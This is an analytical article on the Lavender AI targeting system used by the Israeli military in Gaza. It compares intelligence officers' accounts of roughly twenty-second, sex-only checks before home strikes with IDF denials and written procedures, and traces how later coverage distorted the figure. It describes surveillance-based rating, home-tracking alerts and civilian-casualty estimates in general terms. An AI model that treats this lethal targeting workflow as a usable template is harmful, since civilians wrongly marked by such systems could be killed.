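# Insider Accounts of Twenty-Second Approvals of Lavender Targets in Gaza

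## What Lavender is and how a person becomes a target

Lavender is a computer system that Israeli military intelligence has used in the Gaza Strip. Officers who worked with it say it rates how likely a person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas, the Palestinian movement that led the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel, or of the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer told a reporter, in testimony published in April 2024, that he spent about twenty seconds on each person the system had marked, long enough to check that the person was male. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It says that Lavender is only a database and that an intelligence analyst independently examines every target.

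### The publications and the army

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham first published the testimony on 3 April 2024 in two sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the Gaza war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets. It identifies some of them by an initial, such as A. or B., but names none. Abraham told a panel in Perugia that his method is mostly to telephone people and be curious, and that sometimes they agree to talk.

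A collective of Israeli and Palestinian journalists founded the non-profit behind both outlets. According to +972 Magazine's *Our Story*, the non-profit has published the magazine since 2011 and has co-published Local Call, a Hebrew-language news site, with the organisation Just Vision since 2014. Both outlets are open about their politics. On +972 Magazine's *Local Call* page, the publishers commit the site to democracy, peace and "resisting the occupation", among other aims, and the news agency UPI (2024) calls +972 left-leaning. The 2025 class of Nieman Fellows, who are journalists, gave +972 their award for conscience and integrity, according to Nieman Reports.

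The Guardian ran its own report. Fortune (2024) reported the next day that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so both reports rely on the same testimony.

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence division, intercepts and analyses communications. Its commander, whom Human Rights Watch identifies as Yossi Sariel, published *The Human-Machine Team* under a pen name in 2021. The book argues for a machine that could produce thousands of potential targets in wartime, because it considers human staff too slow to find and approve them. The IDF Spokesperson, the army's press office, answered +972 and Local Call in writing, and the army sent the Guardian a separate reply. In June 2024 the IDF (2024) published a longer account of its procedures, which it has since updated.

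### Incrimination before October 2023

Israeli officers use "incrimination" to mean establishing from intelligence that a person is a militant whom the army may attack. Abraham's sources described how they did this before the war, in a part of his article that also appears in the AI Incident Database's partial copy, *‘Lavender’* (2024).

The army used "human target" only for senior military operatives. Under the rules of its International Law Department, it could kill such a person in his home even if civilians were nearby. The officers said the army chose these targets very carefully because this was an especially brutal way to kill someone and often killed the family too.

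To authorise such a killing, an officer had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing. The officer then had to find out where the man lived and how to trace him, and to know in real time when he was at home. The officers call the process complex and lengthy but don't say how many hours or days it took. It was workable because the list held only a few dozen names, which let intelligence staff handle the cases one at a time.

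### The longer list

On 7 October, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. The officers say the army then decided to start treating every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, regardless of rank or importance.

That created a practical problem. Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, so in many cases intelligence staff did not know who they were. The number of people involved also rose from dozens to tens of thousands. Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. If the old kind of incrimination took one hour per person, a figure used here only for illustration, a list of 37,000 would take 37,000 hours, or about eighteen people working full-time for a year. At twenty seconds per person, it would take about 206 hours, or five or six weeks for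 one officer.

In the first two weeks of the war, the officers said, the army entered several thousand people into its tracking software: members of the Nukhba (Hamas's elite force), its anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. About two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked a sample by hand, the army approved adopting Lavender's lists automatically, having previously used them only as an aid. One officer said that a few weeks later, once ground brigades had entered Gaza, the tracking software held everyone Lavender had marked. The officers disagree on how long the army bombed junior operatives. Another officer, E., said the bombing stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs.

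The IDF told the Guardian that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target "did not change during the course of the war", meaning that members of an organised armed group were lawful targets both before and after October 2023. This does not fully answer the officers, who describe a change in practice. Junior members of Hamas's military wing could have been lawful targets all along, even if the army did not previously hunt them in their homes.

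### Three systems

Lavender marks people as potential targets, while the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) marks buildings and other objects. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, reported that the Gospel generates targets far faster than the army could before. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

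A house can become a target through either the Gospel or Lavender, because the Gospel's targets include the family homes of suspected militants, according to Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not confirm how that tool works. The army's June 2024 account covers the Gospel and Lavender but leaves Where's Daddy? out.

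### From surveillance data to a strike

The officers say that Lavender draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, compares them with known militants and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The IDF disputes this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender simply cross-references existing intelligence. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, however, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool for rating people that the army had used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

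Officers choose a threshold, and Lavender marks everyone whose rating is above it, so the length of the list depends on the threshold. B., the senior officer among Abraham's sources, said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number "changed all the time". He said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold. The 37,000 figure is therefore the number of people marked at a particular threshold, not a count of Hamas's fighters. The IDF denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack.

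The human check came after Lavender had marked a person and before anyone had located him. B. said he would spend twenty seconds on each target "at this stage". If the target was a man, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

B. describes spending about twenty seconds deciding whether a person was a target at all, a step the army calls target identification. Other steps still had to follow before a strike. This is easy to misread because Abraham writes in the introduction to his article that the officer took about twenty seconds "before authorizing a bombing", which sounds as though the entire decision to drop a bomb took that long.

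The army's written procedure assigns two people to this step, an analyst who identifies the target and an authorised intelligence officer who approves the identification. B. describes only his own part. The officers also said that if Lavender had marked a civilian man by mistake, no later step would have caught the error. By their account, then, the later steps dealt with where the man was and who was with him, and nobody rechecked whether he was a militant.

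Surveillance systems link each resident of Gaza to a family house. Officers copied names from Lavender's lists into Where's Daddy? and other tracking software. The software followed thousands of people at once, and when one of them came home, it alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to add to the tracking software. One said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative one day because the pace of attacks had dropped.

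Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives whom Lavender had marked, to save the more expensive guided ones. An unguided bomb would usually bring down the whole house. One of the officers said that the army would not strike a junior operative who lived in a high-rise, because killing him there required a more expensive munition. The IDF says that it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds and that the clear majority of those it uses are precision-guided.

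**The collateral damage estimate.** Before a strike the army forecasts how many civilians it will harm; the Hebrew military acronym for such harm is NAZA. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a good deal of time verifying how many people were in a house. The officers said that software largely replaced this work after 7 October. Their description of the method comes near the end of Abraham's article, which the website Green Social Thought reposted, and it amounts to one multiplication:

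*estimated people in the house = residents before the war × (1 − share of the neighbourhood believed to have left)*

If ten people had lived in a house and the army thought half the neighbourhood had fled, the software counted five. The officers said the results were not always whole numbers. They also said that, to save time, nobody watched the house to check who was inside.

The army then compared the estimate with the number of civilian deaths it was prepared to accept. One officer said that in the first weeks of the war it would accept up to 20 for a junior operative, and another said up to 15. The IDF denies using such fixed limits and says its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike.

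**Strike approval.** According to the army, an operational commander makes the final decision after weighing the intelligence together with legal, humanitarian and other considerations. The IDF insists that the intelligence officers who identify targets do not also decide to strike them. Abraham's sources use looser language. One said that he or she had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of private homes, and the article does not explain how that authority related to a commander's. "Approval" can therefore mean different things in this dispute, and B.'s figure of twenty seconds is not evidence of how long any commander took.

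Hours could still pass between the alert and the bombing. One officer recalled a case in which intelligence located the target at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., but by then he and his family had moved elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had checked after such strikes whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. The officers said the army dropped this check for the junior operatives it had marked using AI, and that they did not know whether those strikes had killed their targets.

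## What the six intelligence officers said in April 2024

Abraham identifies five of his six sources by letter, A. to E. He also quotes "one source" and "another source" without saying whether these are the sixth officer or the other five quoted without their letters, so readers can't work out the number of witnesses by counting quotations. For example, the twenty-second figure appears twice, attributed to "one source" in the introduction and to B. in the body of the article. Both passages describe the officer as a stamp on the machine's decisions, so Abraham is almost certainly quoting the same man twice.

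### The officers

B., a senior officer who used Lavender, is the source Abraham quotes most. The army called him up immediately after 7 October, and he served in a target operation room. Every direct quotation in the article about the sex check, the brief check that a marked person is male, comes from him. He said that as a human he had "zero added value" beyond his stamp of approval. But he also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. He attributed the automation to constant pressure to produce more targets.

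A. also worked in a target operation room. He said the army bombed suspected militants at home "as a first option" because a family home was much easier to hit, and he discussed how many civilians it was willing to kill with them. He regarded killing any Hamas soldier as clearly lawful but objected to the civilian deaths the army accepted. He is not quoted on how long officers spent on each name.

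C. used various automated programs during the war and spoke mainly about bombs, but two of C.'s remarks are relevant to the check. C. said that for junior operatives, "the only question" was whether the collateral damage allowed a strike on the building. This fits B.'s account, because it means nobody was still asking whether the man was a militant by the time staff were choosing a bomb. C. also said that if an attack did not go ahead, staff moved on to the next name. So some people who had passed the check were not bombed, at least not then.

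D. and E. appear late in the article, which the website TRANSCEND reposted in full. The army also called up D. right after 7 October. D. described "hysteria in the professional ranks" and a policy so permissive that it had "an element of revenge", although nobody explicitly told the officers that revenge was the aim. E. said there were regulations, but they were very lenient. Neither officer mentions the sex check.

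Several of the sources are quoted without an identifying letter. One called the junior operatives "garbage targets" because he was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a foot soldier who mattered so little. He still thought them more ethical targets than the evacuated high-rises that the army toppled for deterrence. Another, who had used Lavender, said the army treated mistakes statistically, so an officer who wasn't sure the machine was right about a particular person went ahead anyway because it was right often enough. A third had worked with the team that trained Lavender and objected to the data they used. A fourth defended the practice outright.

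Their reasons for talking also differ. Abraham told Democracy Now!, an American news programme, that he had spoken to members of the military who were "shocked by committing atrocities". B.'s reason was more practical, as he thinks the bombing has made Israelis less safe in the long run because Hamas will find it easier to recruit from Gaza's bereaved families in ten years' time. The officer who described the 3 a.m. bombing of a house the target had already left said the incident made him want to give an interview.

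All six officers agreed to some degree with the army's complaint that Hamas operates from among civilians, and they mentioned tunnels under hospitals and schools, and militants who travel in ambulances. This makes it harder to dismiss them as opponents of the war. It doesn't show that their memories are accurate, and readers outside the two newsrooms can't question them.

### How many officers support each claim

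For some claims Abraham gives the number of officers who made them. For others he writes only "sources" or "the sources".

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four officers |
| An officer spent about twenty seconds on each marked person and did dozens a day | B. alone |
| For junior operatives, the sex check was the only human check before the bombing of a house | "Sources", no number |
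| Officers had to treat Lavender's marking more or less as an order | "Sources", no number |
| The army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war | "The sources", no number |
| The army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives | Three officers |
| The army bombed a family home when the target was not inside | Three officers |
| The mass bombing of junior operatives lasted only a week or two | E. alone |
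| Verifying a junior operative is not worth an officer's time | One officer without a letter |

The lack of a count matters most for the claim that the sex check was the only check. Abraham attributes the claim to "sources," so at least two of the six officers must have made it, but a reader can't tell whether all six described the rule or only B. and one colleague. Abraham did give counts for the bombs and the empty houses. B. supplies all the quoted words, including the ones Abraham uses as a sub-heading.

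The rule still has wider support than the twenty-second figure, which only one officer gave. That isn't surprising, because several people in a unit can know what the procedure required, but each can speak only for how long he himself took. Another officer might have spent five seconds or five minutes on a name and still have followed the same rule.

### The sex check, step by step

Once Lavender had rated someone above the threshold and the name had reached an officer, the officer had to check whether the person was a man. B. described doing this by voice, and said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. According to Abraham, the army reasoned that the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so if the marked person was a woman, the machine had probably made a mistake.

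B. said that if the person was a man, "there would be permission to bomb him, subject to an examination of ..." He doesn't say which recordings the officers listened to, or what they did when they had none. He also doesn't say what happened to a name when the officer heard a woman's voice, though presumably it was removed from the list.

According to the sources, officers did not have to find out why Lavender had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence behind the rating. An officer who had doubts could perhaps have opened the file, but none of the six describes doing so once the army had approved the lists. B. remembers people shouting at his unit for more targets, which probably discouraged such checks.

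The collateral damage check, which came after B.'s twenty-second review, sometimes stopped a strike. B. recalled a period when the army had cut the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and his unit found it very difficult to attack because it could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. But in the first week of the war, B. said, "we attacked almost without considering collateral damage". Even at its strictest, the check covered only the other people in the house, so a strike on a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked could easily pass if he lived alone.

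### Twenty seconds in a working day

B. said he did "dozens" of these checks every day. At twenty seconds each, twenty-four checks would have taken eight minutes and ninety-six would have taken thirty-two, so he must have spent most of his shift on other work, which he doesn't describe.

At twenty seconds each, checking sixty people would have taken B. twenty minutes a day. An officer approving names at that rate for eight hours would have got through 1,440, far more than B. claims. It is also harder to explain the short check by a simple lack of time, because if checking names had been B.'s only job, he could have spent eight minutes on each of the sixty people in an eight-hour day. He said that the short check "saved a lot of time", presumably for his other work.

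His figures don't show how fast the army worked through Lavender's lists, because he doesn't say how many officers were doing the same job. At sixty names a day, one officer would need more than 600 days to get through 37,000 people, while thirty officers would need about three weeks. The figures also don't show whether somebody checked every name.

The twenty-second figure is B.'s recollection. As far as anyone knows, he did not time himself, and twenty is a round number. Elsewhere in the same interview material, he says a human had to do this "for just a few seconds", which sounds shorter. Both could be true if checking the voice took a few seconds and opening the case took the rest, but that is a guess.

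Another of B.'s remarks seems to conflict with the twenty-second figure. Talking about the houses that the air force bombed at 5 a.m., he said, "We didn't go through them one by one". Instead, he said, the unit put everything into automated systems, and a marked person became a target as soon as he was at home. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody looked at each person, even for twenty seconds. B. may have meant that nobody studied the cases properly, or he may have been talking only about the tracking and bombing after the check. Abraham prints both statements and does not reconcile them. Neither version includes a real review of each person's file, so the conflict casts more doubt on the exact figure than on B.'s main allegation.

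### From fuller checks to the sex check alone

B. recalled that while Lavender was still only an aid, "we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused", but he did not describe the checks. The army gave the lists blanket approval about two weeks into the war, around 21 October 2023, after a sample had been checked by hand.

B. says that the sex check became the only check "at some point", once the officers had realised that the system was right most of the time. Abraham's account suggests that this followed the army's blanket approval, but none of the officers gives a date.

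B.'s account does not fit this chronology. B. said that in the first week the army would accept fifteen civilian deaths for each suspected junior militant whom AI had marked. If so, the army was already bombing junior operatives from an AI system's lists at least a week before it approved doing so automatically.

Most likely, Lavender was already marking people while officers were still checking its results more fully, as would be expected if they were using it as an aid. If so, the first week's strikes are not evidence about the twenty-second check, because B.'s unit had not yet adopted it. The words "marked by AI" are Abraham's paraphrase of B., who may have been speaking more loosely about junior targets in general.

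A bigger difficulty is that E. said the heavy bombing of junior operatives ended within a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. On that timeline, the bombing ended at about the time the army gave its blanket approval, so few strikes would have depended on the sex check alone.

Other testimony points to a longer campaign. B. said that the limit on civilian deaths fell after the first week and later rose again, and that in between his unit had trouble attacking family homes, which means it was still trying to bomb people at home after the first week. A. said that the high allowance for civilian deaths lasted for most of the time he served. The officer who said that everyone marked by Lavender ended up in the tracking software placed this a few weeks into the war, once the ground brigades were in Gaza. He is not identified by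 a letter, so he could be A. or B., and E. may be contradicting either two colleagues or three.

E. could also be describing only the heaviest phase. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure. Most homes in Gaza were by then damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had fled, so software that linked a person to a family house had become much less useful.

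Nobody has said how many people the army bombed after nothing more than a sex check. Lavender marked the 37,000 people, but officers may never have reviewed some of them. B. said that "we took out thousands of people" through the automated systems, but he didn't say when, or how many of them had gone through the fuller checks. The number bombed after only a sex check could be fairly small if E. is right about the dates, or in the thousands if the bombing continued for weeks after the approval.

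### The officer who defended the practice

One of the officers not identified by a letter thought the army was right. He argued that verifying a target was worth an intelligence officer's time if the target was a senior Hamas commander, but for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He said nobody has time in a war to incriminate every target, so the army accepts the AI's margin of error and the risk of killing civilians and attacking people by mistake.

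His testimony is useful because he was defending the limited checking and so had no reason to exaggerate how little took place. He does not mention the twenty seconds or the voices, but he confirms the central point that officers did not build an individual case against each junior operative. His account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that an analyst independently examines every target.

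The argument has some force. No intelligence service could have repeated the old process of incrimination for tens of thousands of people during a war, and an officer who spends a day confirming the identity of one foot soldier cannot spend that day on a brigade commander.

The phrase "junior militant" is the weak point because it assumes what incrimination is meant to establish, which is whether someone is a militant at all. Before anyone has checked, he is a man with a high rating who may be a junior operative or a civilian. The officer's ranking of senior over junior targets makes sense for people whose membership is already established. For everyone else, the army saves time by skipping the work that would have found its mistakes. The officer seems to have understood this, since he talks openly about attacking people in error, and he considered those errors acceptable.

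He also leaves out a middle option between full incrimination and relying on the machine. An officer could have spent five or ten minutes looking at why Lavender had marked a person. B. described a workday that included perhaps twenty minutes of checking, which suggests there may have been some room for this. It would have required more officers or fewer targets, and B. said that all the pressure was for more targets.

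B. offered a different defence. He thought people who had just lost friends would be worse than a machine at choosing targets. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This is a reason to let software draw up the list, but it doesn't explain why an officer should then check only the sex of the people on it, unless B. also thought a grieving officer's closer check would do more harm than good.

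### What the Guardian added

The Guardian published its report, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), on 3 April 2024, the same day as Abraham's. Its title comes from words that Abraham attributes to B. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, described the article as relying on the same sources as the +972 report, and this description agrees with what Fortune reported.

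This suggests that McKernan and Davies relied on Abraham's interviews and did not conduct their own. They wrote a separate article, and the Guardian obtained its own reply from the army, in which the army discussed what Lavender is at greater length. The paper's editors also thought the testimony good enough to publish, which gives it some weight because they were risking their own reputation by relying on anonymous witnesses.

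The Guardian's report doesn't add a seventh officer. The figure of twenty seconds goes back to B, whether a later writer cites +972, Local Call, the Guardian or all three.

### How one officer's estimate became an army average

B. said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". Within days, other writers were attributing the figure to other people as well as B.

An ambiguous pronoun may be part of the cause. In his introduction, Abraham writes that, according to one source, "human personnel" often served only as a rubber stamp, and that normally "they would personally devote only about '20 seconds' to each target". Here "they" means the anonymous source, whose sex Abraham had not revealed at that point, but it is very easy to take it to mean the human personnel. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* gives that second reading, saying that human personnel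 served as a rubber stamp, "typically devoting only about 20 seconds to each target". B.'s first-person account in the body of Abraham's article clears up the ambiguity, but it comes thousands of words later.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) published a column on 7 April, four days after the investigation, that described human reviews of AI targets as often a rubber stamp and "as brief as 20 seconds". This wording allows for longer reviews, but the column's next paragraph refers to "the 20-second finding", as if the investigation had established how long reviews took across the whole army.

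Unlike some other accounts, Common Dreams, an American news site, attributed the remark about verifying a target for "just a few seconds" to a source identified as B., as Abraham had.

Later versions are broader. Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*, which includes a photograph from May 2025, has "sources" describing a rubber-stamp approach to targets flagged by "the systems", both in the plural, with "a mere 20 seconds spent on each one". Abraham's sources described the sex check only for people whom Lavender had marked, not for buildings suggested by the Gospel. Arab News then cites Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University and former Israeli intelligence analyst, who said that meaningful human input would be nearly impossible. Part of his reasoning rests on the large number of targets and doesn't depend on how long B. took.

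By December 2026, accounts routinely attributed the twenty-second approvals to officers in the plural. Diario TI's Spanish-language overview, *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos*, says "the officers" spent about twenty seconds on each case, generally just to confirm that the person was a man, though it notes that all of these claims come from anonymous sources.

The biggest change came in Turkish news coverage of a new essay in +972 Magazine, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), published on 30 November 2026. Ben Daniel argues that AI let Israel carry out mass killing while each strike looked legally defensible. After opening with an exchange in the Israeli cabinet about how many targets the air force had struck, he writes of targets generated by the thousand and "approved in seconds", but does not specify how many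 seconds there.

The next day, Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) reported on the essay and called it an investigation. TRT Haber, the news service of Turkey's state broadcaster, carried a report that opens in the same words, so it probably reprinted the agency's text. According to TRT Haber, the +972 investigation stated that the Israeli army sets aside only "ortalama 20 saniye", an average of twenty seconds, to examine targets before an attack.

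The officers' testimony of April 2024 does not support the word "average", whoever introduced it. Calculating an average would require timing many checks by different officers, and no such measurement has been published. B. gave a rough figure for the time he usually spent. TRT Haber's sentence also omits that this figure applied only to junior operatives marked by Lavender. It presents the twenty seconds as the whole examination before an attack, although B. had said that the collateral damage still had to be examined.

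The average across all targets could be very different from B.'s figure even if his account is accurate. If officers spent twenty seconds on each of ninety-nine junior operatives and ten hours on one senior commander, as the officer who defended the practice thought they should, the average would be more than six minutes.

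## What the Israeli army says about human checks

The army has not published its own figure for how long an officer spends on each person Lavender marks. It has answered the testimony by calling Lavender a database and describing the rules its analysts must follow. On most readings, those rules do not allow an officer to approve someone as a target after checking only that person's sex.

### The statements of April 2024

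The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) gives the army's statement to the newspaper in full. The Washington Times (2024) quoted some of the same sentences from the army's website on the evening of 3 April.

The army begins by saying that some of the newspaper's claims are "baseless in fact" and that others reflect a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It doesn't specify which claims it means in each case and never mentions B.'s twenty-second figure, so a reader can't tell whether the army considers that figure an invention or a misunderstanding.

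The army says its analysts use "information management tools" to gather and study intelligence from a variety of sources. Under army directives, they "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in the directives. This requirement is the army's main reply to B.

Two army spokesmen added to this on social media. One of them, Lt Col Peter Lerner (printed as "Werner" in The Washington Times), wrote on 3 April that "NO Hamas individual was automatically approved for attack with an expected 15-20 casualties." Because he wrote "automatically", his statement could still be true if the army approved such strikes one at a time.

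In a statement that UPI reported on 7 April, Nadav Shoshani called Lavender a "mere database" of a kind that other militaries also use, and said the army designed it to aid human analysis, not replace it. He said the decision to attack is a separate process, and that every intelligence target needs the approval of both an intelligence officer and a field commander.

UPI couldn't see what distinction Shoshani was drawing when he said that Lavender is not a list of people the army may attack. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of Hamas members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The army answers, more clearly in the long explanation on its website, that an entry in the database doesn't establish that someone is a member. This reply is coherent, but it makes the analyst's check more important, because someone has to identify any people in Lavender who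 aren't militants before a strike.

The army has not denied that Lavender exists. GZERO Media noted that the army's statement to CNN denied only that it was using AI to identify terrorists. In December 2024 the army told the Washington Post, whose report NZ Herald carried, that claims about its AI endangering lives were "off the mark". It said the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation from the army's "big data processing" systems, which suggests that the systems do more than store data.

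### The written procedure

The IDF published a detailed page on its rules on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. The page doesn't list the changes, and no archived copy of the original has been found, so it is unclear which sentences date from 2024. This section uses the October 2026 wording, some of which may be a later response to criticism.

The rules come mainly from a standard operating procedure of the army's Intelligence Directorate. The IDF summarises this procedure but doesn't reproduce it, and says that it binds every intelligence officer and forms part of their training.

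Three people handle each target in turn. An intelligence analyst, who must be trained and authorised for this work, first identifies the target. If the target is a person, the analyst must establish that he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or is directly taking part in hostilities. The evidence may include satellite images, intercepted communications, informants' reports and captured documents. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification.

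Officers from other professions then study the intelligence and give their views before the case goes to the operational commander, who decides on the strike. The commander must not approve strikes by category, and the army must take feasible precautions before each attack.

The IDF says that this process includes "assessments of distinction", which means separating people who may be attacked from civilians who may not. But Abraham's sources said that if Lavender had marked a civilian man, no later step would have caught the error. If the army did assess distinction again before each strike, a short check at the start would matter less. The page leaves out who makes this assessment and whether that person goes back to the original intelligence.

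Under this procedure, B.'s remark about the twenty seconds can also be read in a way much more favourable to the army, because he didn't say whether he was acting as the analyst or as the authorised officer. If an analyst had already spent an hour on a marked person, the officer who approved the result might reasonably have needed only twenty seconds, and B.'s "stamp of approval" would have been a second signature. The army hasn't made this argument in any of these statements. Abraham's sources also gave testimony that counts against it, saying that the sex check was the only human check.

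The army's general case for the software also has some merit. The army says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians, so analysts have to search through enormous amounts of material. Someone searching by hand could easily miss a record showing, for example, that a man left Hamas years ago. A tool that brings such records together could prevent mistakes if the analyst reads them.

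### "Cannot be solely relied upon"

The IDF says a person's inclusion in Lavender "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify him as a terrorist whom the army may target. An analyst may therefore start from Lavender but needs other information before treating the man as a militant.

The army adds that its tools are not the sole basis for choosing targets "regardless of how accurate they are". This contradicts the officers' account that the army considered a good result on a sample enough to justify adopting the lists automatically. The written rule requires each case to be examined, however accurate the system is.

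The page is more specific about buildings than about people. When the Gospel suggests a building, the suggestion has to be "thoroughly explored", and the analyst must independently examine its basis and validity, looking at the sources behind it and, where relevant, at additional ones. For Lavender, the army says only that the database complements "existing processes" for identifying operatives and distinguishing them from civilians. The army may think that its general procedure covers both tools. But B. was checking people, so the page gives the least detail about the kind of check that is in dispute.

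An army post from November 2023 described the aim for the Gospel as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification, in the translation The Washington Times quoted. A match implies that the person makes a separate identification. But making agreement the goal could be risky if the analyst sees the machine's recommendation first and is under pressure to produce targets.

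On a very literal reading, an officer could perhaps satisfy the rule on Lavender by listening to a voice recording. If the recording is separate from the database entry, an officer who used both did not rely solely on Lavender.

That reading is weak because the rule concerns identifying someone as a terrorist, and a male voice is not evidence of that. The officer's only reason for thinking the man was a militant would still be that Lavender had marked him. The April statement supports that reading even less, because it requires analysts to verify that a target meets the legal definition.

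A recording could provide a proper second basis if an officer listened, for instance, to what the man said about weapons or orders, but B. described nothing of the kind. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that machine learning could in theory help analysts combine intelligence into a rigorous picture of a potential target. A rating and the target's sex are not enough to form such a picture.

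### What the army denies, requires and leaves out

Some of the army's statements are denials of fact, which could be true or false whatever its regulations require. Others describe the regulations.

| The army's statement | Type | How it fits the officers' testimony |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system identifies terrorists or predicts who is one | Denial of fact | Conflicts with their description of ratings |
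| Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack | Denial of fact | Conflicts with their claim that the army used it in this way for a time |
| The tools do not select targets autonomously | Denial of fact | Compatible with B.'s account, in which a person approved each target |
| The tools are not the sole basis for determining targets | Denial of fact | Conflicts with the claim that the sex check was the only check |
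| Analysts must examine each target independently | Requirement | Both can be true if officers skipped the examination |
| An authorised intelligence officer must approve each target | Requirement | Both can be true if the officer approved it in seconds |
| A commander must assess each strike individually | Requirement | Concerns a later decision than B.'s check |

The IDF says that media reports accused it of using AI to select targets autonomously, and calls this "completely false". Abraham's sources made a narrower accusation, that people remained in the process but added almost nothing to it. The army's denial and B.'s account of twenty-second approvals could therefore both be true.

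In late April 2024, Elliott noted in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the army had not explicitly denied the twenty-second review. The current page contains no denial either. It doesn't specify a minimum time per target, what an examination of a person must include, or whether the approving officer sees the raw intelligence or only the analyst's conclusion.

The army also does not say how many of Lavender's suggestions analysts rejected. If analysts had been examining the suggestions properly, they would have turned some down, and the army could cite that number as evidence. The closest evidence comes from Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic, whom Elliott cites as saying that supervising lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets that a machine has proposed. But he gives no rate, and these rejections come after the analyst's work.

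The army does not mention an audit of the approvals from the first months of the war in any of these statements. In April it told the Guardian that "exceptional incidents" undergo thorough examination. These examinations would probably not uncover many wrongly marked men, because a strike that hit the intended house and killed the intended man would not look exceptional, even if he had never been a militant.

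The army may well have records that could settle part of this dispute. Officers presumably entered their approvals on a computer, which could show when they opened and closed each case. Outsiders would learn far more from a summary of those times than from another description of the procedure, and the summary wouldn't have to identify any target or source.

### How the rule and the testimony can both be true

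A rule that every target must be examined doesn't show that anyone followed it. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the two accounts can be reconciled because the army is describing what it built the tools for and how its process should work, while the officers are describing what happened in the first weeks of the war.

Elliott supports this with the pace of the bombing. The Israeli air force said it had dropped 2,000 munitions on 800 targets in the first twenty hours of its campaign, and 6,000 bombs on 3,600 targets after a hundred hours, or about thirty-six targets an hour. Using an estimate from Mimran, Elliott guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were available to assess targets at any one time. Each would have had about seventeen minutes per target, and he doubts they could have made careful decisions at that speed.

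These figures are good evidence of haste but weak evidence about Lavender. The army had probably identified some of the targets before the war, as Elliott accepts. The officers also say that the army began adopting Lavender's lists automatically on a date more than a week after the hundred hours ended. Seventeen minutes is also about fifty times as long as B. said he spent.

In the comments below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox, who had taken part in thousands of target reviews, disputed the argument. Cox said that an army doesn't need a lawyer to look at every file, especially in large-scale combat. Cox also objected to relying on unnamed sources, and thought it just as reasonable to conclude that the army had used technology to follow the law more closely. The point about lawyers weakens Elliott's arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to the analyst's examination, which the army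 itself says is compulsory for every target.

The army presents the separation between the people who identify targets and the people who strike them as a safeguard, and Elliott and Cox also disagree about this separation. Elliott worries about Fire Factory, another Israeli tool, which Mimran describes as merging part of the intelligence work with the choice of weapons. Cox replied that intelligence and operations staff work closely together for good reason, and that keeping them apart would put more civilians at risk. If Cox is right, the army's emphasis on separate roles is less reassuring than it sounds.

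The blanket approval that Abraham reported would also make it difficult to treat all this as a gap between rules and practice. If the army gave that approval, someone with authority had told officers like B. that the examination wasn't necessary, so they were not ignoring an order.

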